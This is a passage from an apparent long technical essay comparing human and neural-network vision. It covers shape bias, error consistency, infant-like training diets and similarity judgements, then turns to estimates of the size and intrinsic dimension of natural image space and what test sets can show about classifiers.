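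In the cue-conflict test, a person who answers "cat" to a cat with an elephant's skin can still see the skin. She may be following a rule about what the word "cat" means, so her answer does not show that she needs the outline to recognise an ordinary cat.

Biederman's 1987 theory of perception, *recognition by components*, holds that people divide an object into simple solids such as bricks, cylinders and cones, of which he needed at most 36 kinds, and register how the solids join. A cup and a bucket have the same two parts, but the cup's handle is at the side and the bucket's is over the top. To test the theory, Biederman erased stretches of contour from line drawings. People recognised the objects well when they could fill in the gaps from the remaining lines, but mostly failed when he had erased a similar amount at the corners and joins that identify the parts. *Contour Integration Underlies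 Human-Like Vision* (2025) extends this kind of test to hundreds of networks. People recognised objects from sparse fragments of contour, while most of the networks did little better than chance.

The theory works best for manufactured objects and broad categories. It explains little about how people tell a leopard from a jaguar, since the two have the same parts in the same places and people, like Khurshudov's classifiers, rely on the coat. People also don't always need the arrangement of the parts, as Burgert's shuffled tiles showed.

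Yuille and Kersten (2006) described the most ambitious of the three abilities, *analysis by synthesis*. Quick cues in the image $I$ suggest candidate scenes $S$, and the brain checks each candidate by asking what image it would have produced:

$$P(S \mid I) \propto P(I \mid S)\,P(S)$$

The first factor on the right is how well the scene explains the image, and the second is how common such scenes are. Spots might suggest a jaguar, but a jaguar does not explain the cushions and armrests, so that candidate fails. The theory accounts well for some habits of human vision, such as assuming that light comes from above when shading is ambiguous. It is harder to show that the brain generates and compares images when it recognises a cat. Nobody could search all possible scenes, so the theory also depends heavily on quick cues to suggest candidates.

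Image generators allow a partial test, because researchers can use them as classifiers by finding the label that best accounts for a picture. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports a shape bias of 99% for the generator Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti, compared with 92–99% for individual people. But synthesis may explain less of this bias than these results suggest. The shape bias of an ordinary ResNet-50 rose from 21% to 78% when the researchers trained and tested it on pictures with the kind of noise that some image generators learn to remove.

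### Failing on the same images

If two observers use the same strategy, they should find the same pictures difficult. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, turned this into a measure called *error consistency*. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of pictures that two observers either both get right or both get wrong. Observers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ whose mistakes were unrelated would still agree on a share

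$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

of the pictures. Error consistency is the agreement beyond that, as a fraction of the most there could be. Statisticians know it as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose a person and a network each label 80 of 100 pictures correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the expected share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong is $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$. The actual share depends on how many pictures they both get wrong.

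| Mistakes on the same pictures | Pictures with the same outcome | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68 | 0 |
| 12 | 84 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 100 | 1 |

Both observers are 80% accurate in every row, so accuracy cannot distinguish these cases. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that when two observers are equally accurate, $\kappa$ is the share of answers one would have to copy from the other to produce their agreement, if it answered the rest independently.

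On cue-conflict images, Geirhos and colleagues found a $\kappa$ of 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and a ResNet-50. In the example above, two people would share about nine mistakes and a person and the network about five, compared with four by chance alone. AlexNet, from 2012, scored 0.080 with people. CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the primate visual system, scored 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50.

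The gap between 0.331 and 0.068 is partly an effect of unequal accuracy. Klein and colleagues point out that $\kappa$ cannot be high when one observer is right much more often than the other. Suppose the shape counts as the right answer, and people give it for 80% of cue-conflict images while a network gives it for 20%, roughly the average that Kim's group found for networks of this kind. Even if the network were right only on images that people also got right, $\kappa$ could not exceed 0.12, which makes a score of 0.068 look much less damning. Accuracies on silhouettes were closer, at 75% for people and 54% for the networks, which allows a $\kappa$ of up to 0.56. On silhouettes, the networks with better ImageNet scores did make somewhat more human-like mistakes.

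#### What newer models score

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 kinds of altered picture, including sketches, blurred pictures and pictures with added noise. The best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most of them, but their mistakes followed a different pattern. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures, had the highest error consistency with people, 0.281, against 0.208 for ResNet-50. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million pictures, was more accurate than the people overall but scored only 0.169. The figure between people is about 0.39, according to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026).

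On five of the 17 sets behind the averages (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures), the more accurate a model was, the more its mistakes resembled people's. On the other twelve, more accurate models did not make more humanlike mistakes.

The networks agreed with each other far more than with people, and the training pictures seemed to matter more than the design. On sketches, $\kappa$ was 0.74 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which has a quite different design, but 0.44 between ResNet-50 and a network of the same design trained on repainted pictures. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same collection find the same shortcuts in it.

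Later models still differ from people in the errors they make. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports the most human-like errors of any model measured by then, and a shape bias of 87%. On *LAION-C* (2025), a newer set of heavily altered pictures, error consistency between people and models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 2021 data, sorting the alterations by how much they lowered people's accuracy. Models trained with captions were the most human-like throughout, but none came close to the level of agreement between people. Convolutional networks were closer to people than vision transformers were on mildly altered pictures, but did worse than transformers on badly degraded ones.

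Xu and colleagues also checked whether observers who were both wrong gave the same wrong answer, which $\kappa$ ignores. On mildly altered pictures, several models shared people's wrong answers nearly as much as people shared each other's. So a distortion that makes a person mistake one thing for another will often cause a network to make the same mistake.

Rankings of individual models are not very reliable. Klein and colleagues recalculated the 2021 scores with margins of error and found that each model's margin overlapped with its neighbours' in the ranking. They still found a gap between people and machines.

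A higher shape bias does not necessarily make a network's mistakes more like people's, either. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) reports that further training on altered pictures raised a ResNet's shape bias but lowered its error consistency with people, a measure of how much the network and people err on the same pictures.

### Ways in which people resemble networks

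People also use the background to recognize objects. In a 1975 experiment, Stephen Palmer showed people a scene and then briefly showed them an object. They identified a loaf of bread more accurately after seeing a kitchen than after seeing an unrelated place, and they made more mistakes when the scene suggested a different object of similar shape. Xiao's group measured both effects in networks, which backgrounds can also help or mislead.

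Human vision seems to keep little more than a summary of texture away from the centre of gaze. Freeman and Simoncelli (2011) generated pictures that shared only certain statistics of local texture, averaged over patches that grew larger towards the edge of the picture. The pictures looked badly garbled when inspected, but people who kept their eyes on the centre could not tell two of them apart. This summary resembles BagNet's description of a picture, though BagNet's is cruder because it discards position entirely.

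People can sometimes predict how a network will label an image built to mislead it. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), Zhou and Firestone showed people such images, many of which look like static or abstract patterns, and asked which label a computer would give them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that people picked the computer's label well above chance for most of the images. But guessing the label correctly does not show that people and networks recognize images in the same way. When Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers re-examined the work in 2020, they found that the agreement was weak and depended on the choice of images and alternative labels.

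Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) avoided the first difficulty by asking people about the pictures instead of the machine. They altered photographs very slightly to push a network towards a label such as "cat", then asked people which of two altered photographs looked more like a cat. People chose the one altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two steps on a scale of 256. People may therefore perceive some of the faint patterns that Ilyas's group found in photographs. But the same change that slightly shifts people's forced choices can completely reverse a network's answer, and this difference in size matters most to anyone who relies on the answer.

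The other similarities are limited in the same way. People get only a blurry summary of what is at the edge of their vision, but they can turn their eyes to look at it directly. They expect to see bread in a kitchen, but they can still recognize a cow on a beach.

### Whether the comparisons are fair

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone argues that many published differences between people and machines reflect how they were tested more than what they can do. He borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it shows under particular conditions. For example, a person sees sharply only at the centre of gaze, while a network receives every pixel at full resolution. A person asked about a strange picture can say that it looks like static, but a classifier has to choose a label from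 its list. Firestone proposes giving each the other's limitations, or adapting the task so that both face an equivalent one.

In 2016, Ullman and colleagues cropped and blurred pictures step by step until most people could no longer recognise the object. The share of people who succeeded fell sharply at a particular step, by 0.71 on average between the last recognisable crop and the next one. This drop is called the *recognition gap*. For the computer models it was 0.14, and Ullman's group concluded that people use features the models lack. But they had chosen the crops by the point at which people failed. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes later work with crops chosen by a machine, in which a deep network had a moderately large gap and people had a small one. In both studies, the larger gap appeared in whichever group, people or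 machines, had been used to choose the crops.

Error consistency is less open to this objection. People and networks label the same pictures and choose from the same 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues showed people each picture for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a patterned image that cut further processing short, to keep the comparison fair to networks that process a picture in a single pass. The main remaining unfairness is the mismatch in accuracy. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing pictures that people get right half the time, because $\kappa$ then measures copied answers whatever the network's accuracy.

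Firestone's point is strongest against claims about what a network is *able* to perceive. It is a weaker defense of the claim that a network can safely replace a person. A classifier that must choose from a fixed list in a test usually must choose from the same list in use, and the constraint that makes the experiment unfair will then cause real mistakes.

### Training a network on an infant's view

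Any difference between networks and people could come from the network's design or from what it has seen. Infants' vision starts out blurred, faded and low in contrast and takes years to mature, whereas networks normally train on sharp colour photographs from the first step. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a sequence closer to the human one.

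They collected measurements of human vision from birth to 25 years and matched each stage of training to an age. Early in training the pictures were blurred and nearly grey, and they became sharper and more colourful as the simulated age rose. For contrast, the researchers split each picture into wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine detail, and removed every wave weaker than a threshold:

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\; 1)}$$

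Here $t$ is the simulated age in months, $P_{\max}$ is the strength of the strongest wave in the picture, and $C_t$ is human contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how strong the filter is at birth and how fast it fades. All tests of the network used sharp pictures.

The table shows ResNet-50 networks trained on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million pictures in 565 everyday categories. The networks differ only in their filter settings.

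| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp pictures throughout | 34% | 63.0% |
| Infant's view, tuned for accuracy | 70% | 65.0% |
| Infant's view, balanced | 83% | about 4 points below the first row |
| Infant's view, tuned for shape | 90% | lower than the other versions |

Children aged four to six score about 88%. The balanced version of the method also raised shape bias in eight other designs, both convolutional networks and transformers.

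Shape bias is a poor measure on its own, for the reasons that Kim's and Burgert's groups gave, so a second test matters more. It uses pictures of scenes whose contents are arranged to form a hidden shape. The network tuned for shape identified the hidden shape in 36% of them, compared with 9% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 21% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the large commercial models in the comparison. A network trained on repainted pictures identified only 14%, despite its high shape bias, and it also did poorly on Doshi's anagrams. Networks therefore seem to learn something from the infant's view that they don't learn from repainted pictures, though the best network still missed nearly two thirds of the shapes.

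The development of contrast increased shape bias more than the development of sharpness did, although earlier work had concentrated on blur. In a smaller version of the experiment, networks trained with only the development of contrast reached a shape bias of 73%. Those trained with only the development of sharpness reached 41%, slightly above the ordinary 34%. Lu and colleagues explain that the strongest waves in a picture carry the overall layout of an object, while the weak ones carry mostly texture. The filter therefore makes texture unavailable while the network is forming its first features.

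The order of the filters also mattered, since a network trained with them in random order relied less on shape than one trained with them in order from infancy to adulthood. This seems to conflict with the experiments by Park's group, in which early training on unreliable textures gave almost no lasting protection. The results may differ because Park's networks were then trained on pictures whose texture always predicted the label, while Lu's were trained on ordinary photographs, where texture is only a fairly good guide.

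These results add to the evidence from repainted pictures that a preference for texture comes from training, not from the design of convolutional networks. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data and learning algorithms* (2023) makes the same diagnosis in its title. The study by Lu and colleagues is weaker as an explanation of how children learn to see. Infants move about, handle things and see the world in motion. Nobody tells them the category of each object either, although the method also worked when the networks trained without labels. Lu and colleagues also warn against treating their filter as an accurate picture of what infants see.

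### What people consider similar

People also know how categories relate to one another, and ordinary training does little to teach a network this. The cross-entropy loss rewards a classifier for telling lizards from leaves, but not for learning that a lizard has more in common with a dog than with a leaf. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) compared people and models on an odd-one-out task, in which each saw three pictures and chose the one that least belonged.

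When two of the pictures came from one category and the third from another, classifiers agreed with people's majority choice up to 94% of the time. When all three came from broadly different categories, a standard vision transformer agreed with the majority only 36% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Its internal description of a lizard was close to those of some plants and fruits, which shared the lizard's texture, colour or background.

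To correct this, the researchers first adjusted one large model until it imitated people's choices on an existing set of judgements. They then used that model to produce choices for many triplets of ImageNet pictures, and trained other models to match those choices. The trained models' agreement with people on the broad comparisons rose to between 66% and 69%. This is higher than the 62% agreement among people, which is possible because the models' target was the majority choice and individuals often depart from it. The models also became less certain about the triplets that people took longest to judge.

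A network could learn from this that lizards belong with dogs and still recognise the lizard by the leaf it sits on. But the training did help with unfamiliar pictures. With a single labelled example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and image collection. Every model also improved on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong and people do not, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

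## How large the space of natural images is

The claim that nobody can list all natural images usually comes with an enormous number. Published figures and rough estimates differ by hundreds of thousands of orders of magnitude, because some people count arrays of pixels, while others count arrangements of a scene or directions in which photographs vary. The largest of these figures is the least useful for understanding classifiers.

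### Every possible array of pixels

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a standard file stores each one in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. The number of different arrays is therefore

$$256^{150{,}528} = 2^{1{,}204{,}224} \approx 10^{362{,}507}$$

Nearly all possible images look like static. Ruderman (1994) suggests generating random images on a computer to see that most possible images never appear in nature. Natural images make up an infinitesimal fraction of the total.

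Photographs are so rare among pixel arrays because they are *redundant*, meaning that some of their pixels can be guessed from others. A pixel in a blue sky usually has blue neighbours, and an edge usually continues in the same direction. *Entropy* measures what remains after the guessing. If $p(x)$ is the probability of meeting image $x$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

The entropy $H$ is the smallest average number of bits that can record an image, and the source behaves roughly as if it produced $2^H$ equally likely images. Nobody knows $p(x)$ for whole photographs, but Chandler and Field (2007) estimated the entropy of patches of 8 by 8 pixels from the distances between similar patches. Natural patches had less than half the entropy of random noise. They also had less than 60% of the entropy of noise with the same mix of broad and fine variation, so the redundancy involves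 more than neighbouring pixels having similar brightness. The estimates are rough because Chandler and Field had to extrapolate for patches larger than 3 by 3 pixels.

If whole photographs also had half the entropy of noise, there would be about $10^{181{,}000}$ of them. The real number is probably much lower, since distant parts of a photograph also help to predict each other.

Even a correct figure would prove little, because it would include many pictures that nobody could tell apart. If every value in one photograph can stay the same or move up or down by one level, there are $3^{150{,}528}$, or about $10^{71{,}820}$, possible arrays that a person would call the same photograph. A network may not treat them all alike, since adversarial perturbations are changes of roughly this kind. But an opponent has to search for such changes, and the surprises that matter here come from pictures that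 look different to people.

Pavlidis (2009), in *The Number of All Possible Meaningful or Discernible Pictures*, counts only pictures that a camera could plausibly take. He divides a photograph of bright sky into a 10 by 10 grid, where each square either contains a flying bird or is empty. Every result is a believable picture of birds in the sky, and there are $2^{100}$ of them, more than $10^{30}$. With a 20 by 20 grid and 100 possible contents for each square, the number rises to $10^{800}$. In an informal test, people spotted a single changed square on a 6 by 6 board of black and white squares within a second or two, and there are about 69 billion such boards.

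Pavlidis rightly concludes that research cannot rely on knowing all possible images, whichever number is correct. But his bird example also shows why a huge number of images need not be a problem. A program only has to learn to tell a bird from empty sky in one square, and it can then deal with all $2^{100}$ pictures by checking 100 squares.

### Thirteen settings for one object

A photographer doesn't choose pixels one by one. The picture results from a scene, some light and a camera, so Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, count the settings of those instead. They imagine a graphics program that draws a single object from 13 numbers, which fix such things as the camera's position, the lighting and the object's texture. If each number can take 1,000 values, the program can draw

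$$1{,}000^{13} = 10^{39}$$

different images. They compare this with the roughly $10^9$ images that a person sees in a year, at 30 images a second. (This counts the hours of sleep, and it treats two nearly identical glimpses of the same wall as different images.) At that rate, seeing everything the program can draw would take $10^{30}$ years.

A thousand values per setting is a generous estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. Ten values per setting give $10^{13}$ images, and three give about 1.6 million, not much more than the contest version of ImageNet contains. So we need to establish how far a setting can move before a classifier's answer changes.

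A network that does well from one camera position may do badly from another not very far away. Yuille and Liu describe a 2016 experiment in which Qiu and Yuille drew a sofa in a computer-generated room and tested Faster R-CNN, a network that finds and labels objects, on the pictures. They scored it by *average precision*, which is 1 when the network finds every sofa without raising false alarms. From one side, the score was 1.0 with the camera 30 degrees above the horizontal and 0.1 with the camera at 60 degrees. Testing only the lower angle would have missed this failure. Yuille and Liu suggest that the training pictures favoured particular viewpoints.

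The number of combinations matters only if the settings interact. If each of the 13 settings affected the classifier's answer separately, a researcher could vary them one at a time and try every value with 13,000 images. If they interacted only in pairs, 78 million images would be enough to try every pair of values.

Yuille and Liu illustrate an interaction with a photograph of a monkey in a jungle, into which researchers had pasted a guitar. The network labelled the monkey a person and the guitar a bird. They guess the reason is that people carry guitars more often than monkeys do, and that a bird is more likely than a guitar in a jungle. Each mistake depended on the combination, so testing monkeys and guitars separately would not have revealed it. One edited picture is weak evidence, but the experiments with swapped backgrounds showed the same kind of dependence across many categories.

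Real scenes have more than one object, which makes the combinations multiply much faster. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five kinds of object from a list of 1,000, before deciding where to put them. Even if each of the 1.2 million pictures in ImageNet's contest version showed a different combination of five, together they would cover only about one in seven million of the combinations. Objects also hide parts of each other. If an object has 20 parts and any of them can be hidden, there are about a million patterns of visible parts. Yuille and Liu add that an object's context can change in endless ways.

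They don't claim that this happens in every task. Their main exception is medical images, because the body limits the variety, since the pancreas is always very close to the duodenum. But anatomy doesn't limit how the images are made, and a network can still learn which hospital an X-ray came from. The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, a shorter 2019 version of their paper, calls the known failures early warning signs and says that none is necessarily a "deal-breaker".

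This count is more relevant than the count of pixel arrays because it counts combinations of changes in the world. No collection can contain all $10^{39}$ combinations, but this does not establish whether a classifier needs to see every one.

### The directions in which photographs vary

The number of settings, 13, was a choice, and another program might use 8 or 200. It would help to measure the variety in the photographs directly.

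Suppose a camera photographs a cup on a turntable under a fixed lamp. Every picture has 150,528 values, but a single number, the angle of the turntable, determines them all. If the lamp can also be dimmed, two numbers determine them. The *intrinsic dimension* of a collection of pictures, written $d$, is the number of independent directions in which the pictures vary locally. Many researchers believe that natural images have a low intrinsic dimension, partly because each photograph has many near-copies that differ only in simple ways, such as brightness or contrast.

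One can estimate $d$ by counting neighbours. If points lie along a line, looking twice as far from one of them finds twice as many neighbours. On a surface it finds four times as many, and in $d$ dimensions $2^d$ times as many. When $d$ is large, most neighbours are therefore at nearly the same distance. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, turned this into an estimate for image collections. For each picture $x$ they found the $k$ most similar pictures, with $T_j(x)$ as the distance to the $j$-th nearest, and computed

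$$\hat{d}(x) = \frac{k-1}{\ln\dfrac{T_k(x)}{T_1(x)} + \dots + \ln\dfrac{T_k(x)}{T_{k-1}(x)}}$$

They then combined the results for many pictures by averaging $1/\hat{d}(x)$ and dividing 1 by that average. An estimate of 26 with $k = 3$ means the third-nearest picture is typically only about 4% further away than the two nearer ones.

| Collection | $k=3$ | $k=5$ | $k=10$ | $k=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
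| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| MS-COCO (everyday scenes) | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

On these figures, ImageNet's pictures vary in 26 to 43 directions instead of 150,528. These estimates may be too low. Pope and colleagues checked the method on pictures of basenji dogs from an image generator that takes 128 numbers as input. They set an upper limit on the true dimension by fixing some of those numbers. With 10,000 pictures and $k = 20$, a limit of 16 gave an estimate of 19 and a limit of 32 gave 28, but limits of 64 and 128 gave 32 and 31. The estimate stopped rising perhaps because the dogs did not vary in that many ways, but also because there were too few pictures.

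A test with noise supports the second explanation. When the researchers added noise with 2,560 independent directions to CIFAR-10, the dimension estimates reached only 136 to 197. They also attribute the low estimates to the shortage of pictures. In a high-dimensional collection, even the nearest pictures are far apart, and this sparsity makes the dimension hard to measure.

Other estimators also give conflicting results. Pope and colleagues tried four on CIFAR-10 and got dimensions of 7, 11, 21 and 96. They prefer the one that gave 21 because it did best on generated pictures of known dimension. That is a fair reason, but the spread leaves a lot of doubt about the estimates for ImageNet.

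#### How far away the nearest training picture is

We can use intrinsic dimension to estimate *coverage*, the extent to which a set of images includes, or lies close to, every kind of image a classifier may meet. Dividing each of the $d$ directions into ten steps gives a grid of $10^d$ cells, so 30 directions give $10^{30}$ cells. ImageNet's 1.2 million training pictures could fill every cell only if there were six directions or fewer.

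Collecting more pictures brings them closer together very slowly. If $N$ pictures spread evenly over the space, the typical distance from a new picture to the nearest one shrinks as

$$r \propto N^{-1/d}$$

Halving the distance therefore takes $2^d$ times as many pictures.

| Intrinsic dimension | Cells, at ten per direction | Times as many pictures to halve the distance | Fall in the distance from 1,000 times as many pictures |
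|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | $10^{13}$ | 8,192 | 41% |
| 26 | $10^{26}$ | 67 million | 23% |
| 30 | $10^{30}$ | 1.1 billion | 21% |
| 43 | $10^{43}$ | 8.8 trillion | 15% |

At $d = 30$, halving the distance for ImageNet would take about $10^{15}$ pictures. Low intrinsic dimension makes the problem much smaller than the pixel count suggests, but still far too large to solve by collecting photographs.

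Pope and colleagues generated pictures of two breeds of dog and trained ResNet-18 networks to tell them apart. The networks needed more training examples when the pictures varied in more directions. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side barely changed the number needed, so having 150,528 values in a picture is not in itself an obstacle to learning.

These calculations are too pessimistic because they measure distance in pixel values, by which a photograph of a fence and the same photograph shifted slightly to one side may be very far apart. A network that ignores such shifts has far less to cover. The calculations are also too optimistic because they describe only the images in the collection. ImageNet's intrinsic dimension describes how its pictures vary relative to one another and gives no information about kinds of scene that the collection lacks. A photograph of a leopard-print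 sofa may differ from every training picture in a way that counting neighbours within ImageNet could not reveal.

### Rules that do not need a picture in every cell

Networks learn to recognise each ImageNet category from about 1,200 pictures, which fill a negligible share of the cells in any of these grids. They must therefore be learning without examples from almost all of the cells. An obvious explanation is that a good rule gives the right answer in many cells at once.

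Smoothness is one property that allows this. Take a classifier with two labels and a score $f(x)$ whose sign gives the answer, and suppose that the score can change by at most $L$ for each unit of distance. Then every picture closer to $x$ than

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{L}$$

gets the same label as $x$. If $L$ is small and the scores are large, each training picture settles the label for a wide region around it, and the grid can be much coarser. For ordinary networks, the existence of adversarial perturbations shows that this guaranteed distance is tiny. They may still behave smoothly in most directions, since the perturbations are unusual and someone has to search for them.

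Smoothness can also help outside the region that supplied the training data. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that, for functions of infinitely many variables and under certain conditions, the error outside that region keeps shrinking as the approximation becomes more detailed, though perhaps more slowly than the error inside it. The paper is not about images, and one of its main guarantees requires prior information about how much each variable matters. An image classifier has to learn this from its training images, and one that relies on a shortcut has learned it wrongly.

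A smooth rule can also be wrong. "Cow if there is grass" is simple and gives an answer in every cell of the grid, including those without training pictures. Suppose that pictures vary only in whether they show a cow and whether they show grass, and that the training pictures always show both or neither. Two of the four combinations are missing, and another billion pictures from the same source would not supply them. With only four cells, the size of the space is not the problem. The argument from smoothness works only if the training pictures also rule out the simple rules that go wrong elsewhere.

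### Building scenes from parts

Yuille and Liu think deep networks "in their current forms" are highly unlikely to be able to handle the combinatorial explosion. They propose *compositionality*, the principle that complicated things consist of simpler parts put together by rules. A model that learned the parts and rules from a limited number of pictures could interpret combinations that were not in those pictures. It would treat a scene the way the bird detector treats the sky, except that the objects in a scene overlap and affect one another's appearance.

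They illustrate this with CAPTCHAs, the distorted and overlapping letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. The possible images are too numerous to sample, since any letter can appear in many fonts and hide part of any other. George and colleagues (2017) built a model that represents a letter's shape separately from its surface appearance. It works in two stages:

1. Detectors for small parts propose letters that might be present.
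2. The model checks whether the proposed letters, taken together, account for the whole image. A missing stroke does not count against an "R" if another letter covers the place where the stroke should be.

According to Yuille and Liu, such models do well on these images, but deep networks do much worse. The second stage is analysis by synthesis, the theory of human vision that Yuille and Kersten had described.

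The answer depends on two assumptions. The first is that the world consists of reusable parts. Yuille and Liu support this with a remark by the mathematician Stuart Geman, "the world is compositional or God exists", explaining that otherwise God would have had to wire human intelligence by hand. Since people do learn to see from limited experience, this is a reasonable argument that *some* learner can exploit structure in the world, but it doesn't show that the structure is a grammar of parts. A leopard differs from a jaguar in its coat, for instance, rather than in how its limbs are arranged.

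The other assumption is that a program can find the right parts and rules. Yuille and Liu admit that learning them is hard and that even the form of the rules is debatable. The checking stage also needs a model of how each object and scene produces an image, which they say researchers had built for only a few things, such as faces, letters and regular textures. Image generators have improved greatly since 2018, when Yuille and Liu found them disappointing for this purpose, but a generator that can paint a monkey with a guitar doesn't necessarily recognise one. Streets also lack the known alphabet of symbols that a CAPTCHA has.

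Deep networks already build later features out of earlier ones, but Yuille and Liu say this isn't compositionality in their sense because the parts aren't explicit. They dismiss rather quickly the possibility that a network could learn to treat parts and contexts separately without being designed to. The SigLIP model was not built around an explicit grammar, yet it did far better than a ResNet-50 on the visual anagrams.

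### Direct fit and the dispute over interpolation

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct Fit to Nature*, take the opposite view from Yuille and Liu. They argue that neither brains nor networks need to discover the simple rules behind what they see. In their view, a learner with enough parameters and a dense, wide sample of the world can fit the data directly and handle new cases by *interpolation*, working out an answer from the known cases around them. They accept that this fails outside the region the sample covers.

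*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* applies the idea of direct fit to simulations of how newborn animals learn to see. It describes a blind process, similar to natural selection, that gradually adjusts a network's millions of parameters to fit the views it receives. With enough data, the network's internal descriptions should reflect the objects and scenes that produced the views. The researchers conclude that direct fit is a viable way to learn to see.

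Direct fit can explain recognition in general only if the sample is dense in the space the learner uses. The sample cannot be dense in the space that Pope and colleagues measured. At $10^9$ images a year, a person sees fewer than $10^{11}$ in 80 years, enough to fill a grid with ten steps per direction in at most ten directions. The learner must therefore discard most of the variation and compare images along the few directions that matter. Successive views of a moving object may help, since they show which changes leave the object the same. New images must also fall within the sampled region. On this theory, a person recognises a leopard-print sofa because it is close to familiar sofas when the pattern is ignored, while a network that cannot ignore the pattern places the sofa among the cats.

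#### What counts as inside

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) attacks the idea that interpolation explains the success of networks. Its title uses a strict definition. A new picture $x$ is a case of interpolation if it is a weighted average of training pictures,

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i x_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i = 1$$

and a case of extrapolation if it is not. The set of all such averages is the *convex hull* of the training set. For points on a line, it is the stretch from the lowest to the highest. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

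In many dimensions, a new point is almost always outside. It only has to be more extreme than every training point in a single direction, and there are very many directions. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points spread evenly through a ball. As the dimension $d$ grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull goes to 1 if the number of training points exceeds

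$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

and to 0 if it is smaller. The theorem describes a limit, so it gives only a rough guide for any particular $d$. At $d = 100$ the threshold is about 11 trillion points.

They found the same pattern in photographs. When they compared only a few pixels from the middle of each picture, some test pictures lay inside the hull of the training pictures, but the share fell towards zero as they included more pixels. The same happened with the internal descriptions of a trained ResNet-18, which consist of 512 numbers per picture. When the researchers picked 10 of these numbers at random, 90% of ImageNet's test pictures lay inside the hull. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

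Low intrinsic dimension does not change this. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one, because points on it vary only along the curve. If a million points on the circle are joined to their neighbours by straight lines, any new point on the circle still lies outside the resulting polygon, although extremely close to one of the million. The dimension that matters for the hull is that of the smallest flat space containing the data, which is two for the circle and can be very large for photographs.

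The circle also shows a weakness in using this result against direct fit. Under the usual strict definition, the new point counts as extrapolation, even though it lies between two known points by any ordinary standard and a learner that had worked out the curve could interpolate along it. The result therefore rules out the explanation that networks succeed because new pictures are averages of old ones, but they may still succeed because new pictures resemble old ones in some learned description. Balestriero and colleagues themselves conclude that this definition is a poor guide to how well a network will do.

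We also cannot conclude that a classifier will fail on an image just because the image is outside the convex hull of the training images. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out that, when the intrinsic dimension is high, a network must extrapolate even on test data from the same distribution as its training data, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary. In a ball with 30 dimensions, 96% of the volume is in the outer tenth of the radius. A picture of a cow on a beach is presumably outside the hull, but so are nearly all of ImageNet's own test pictures, and networks label most of those correctly.

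Distance from the hull might separate the two cases better. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that test pictures fall outside the hull, even when a network's description has only 64 dimensions, but finds the extent of the extrapolation "significant yet limited". A useful measure should give a small distance for an ordinary test picture and a large one for the cow on the beach. Pixel distance is unlikely to do this. Distance in a network's own description may not either, since a network that relies on grass to recognize cows could place the cow on the beach among its pictures of the seaside.

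## What a test set can and cannot show

The precision of a random sample depends on the number of images in it, and hardly at all on the number it was drawn from. A test can therefore measure a classifier's average accuracy well while covering almost none of the possible images. Yuille and Liu conclude from their count of $10^{39}$ images that testing a classifier on a finite number of randomly drawn images becomes impractical, but the count alone doesn't support this.

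### Precision and population size

Suppose that a classifier mislabels a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent test images. With 95% confidence, its true error rate lies within about

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

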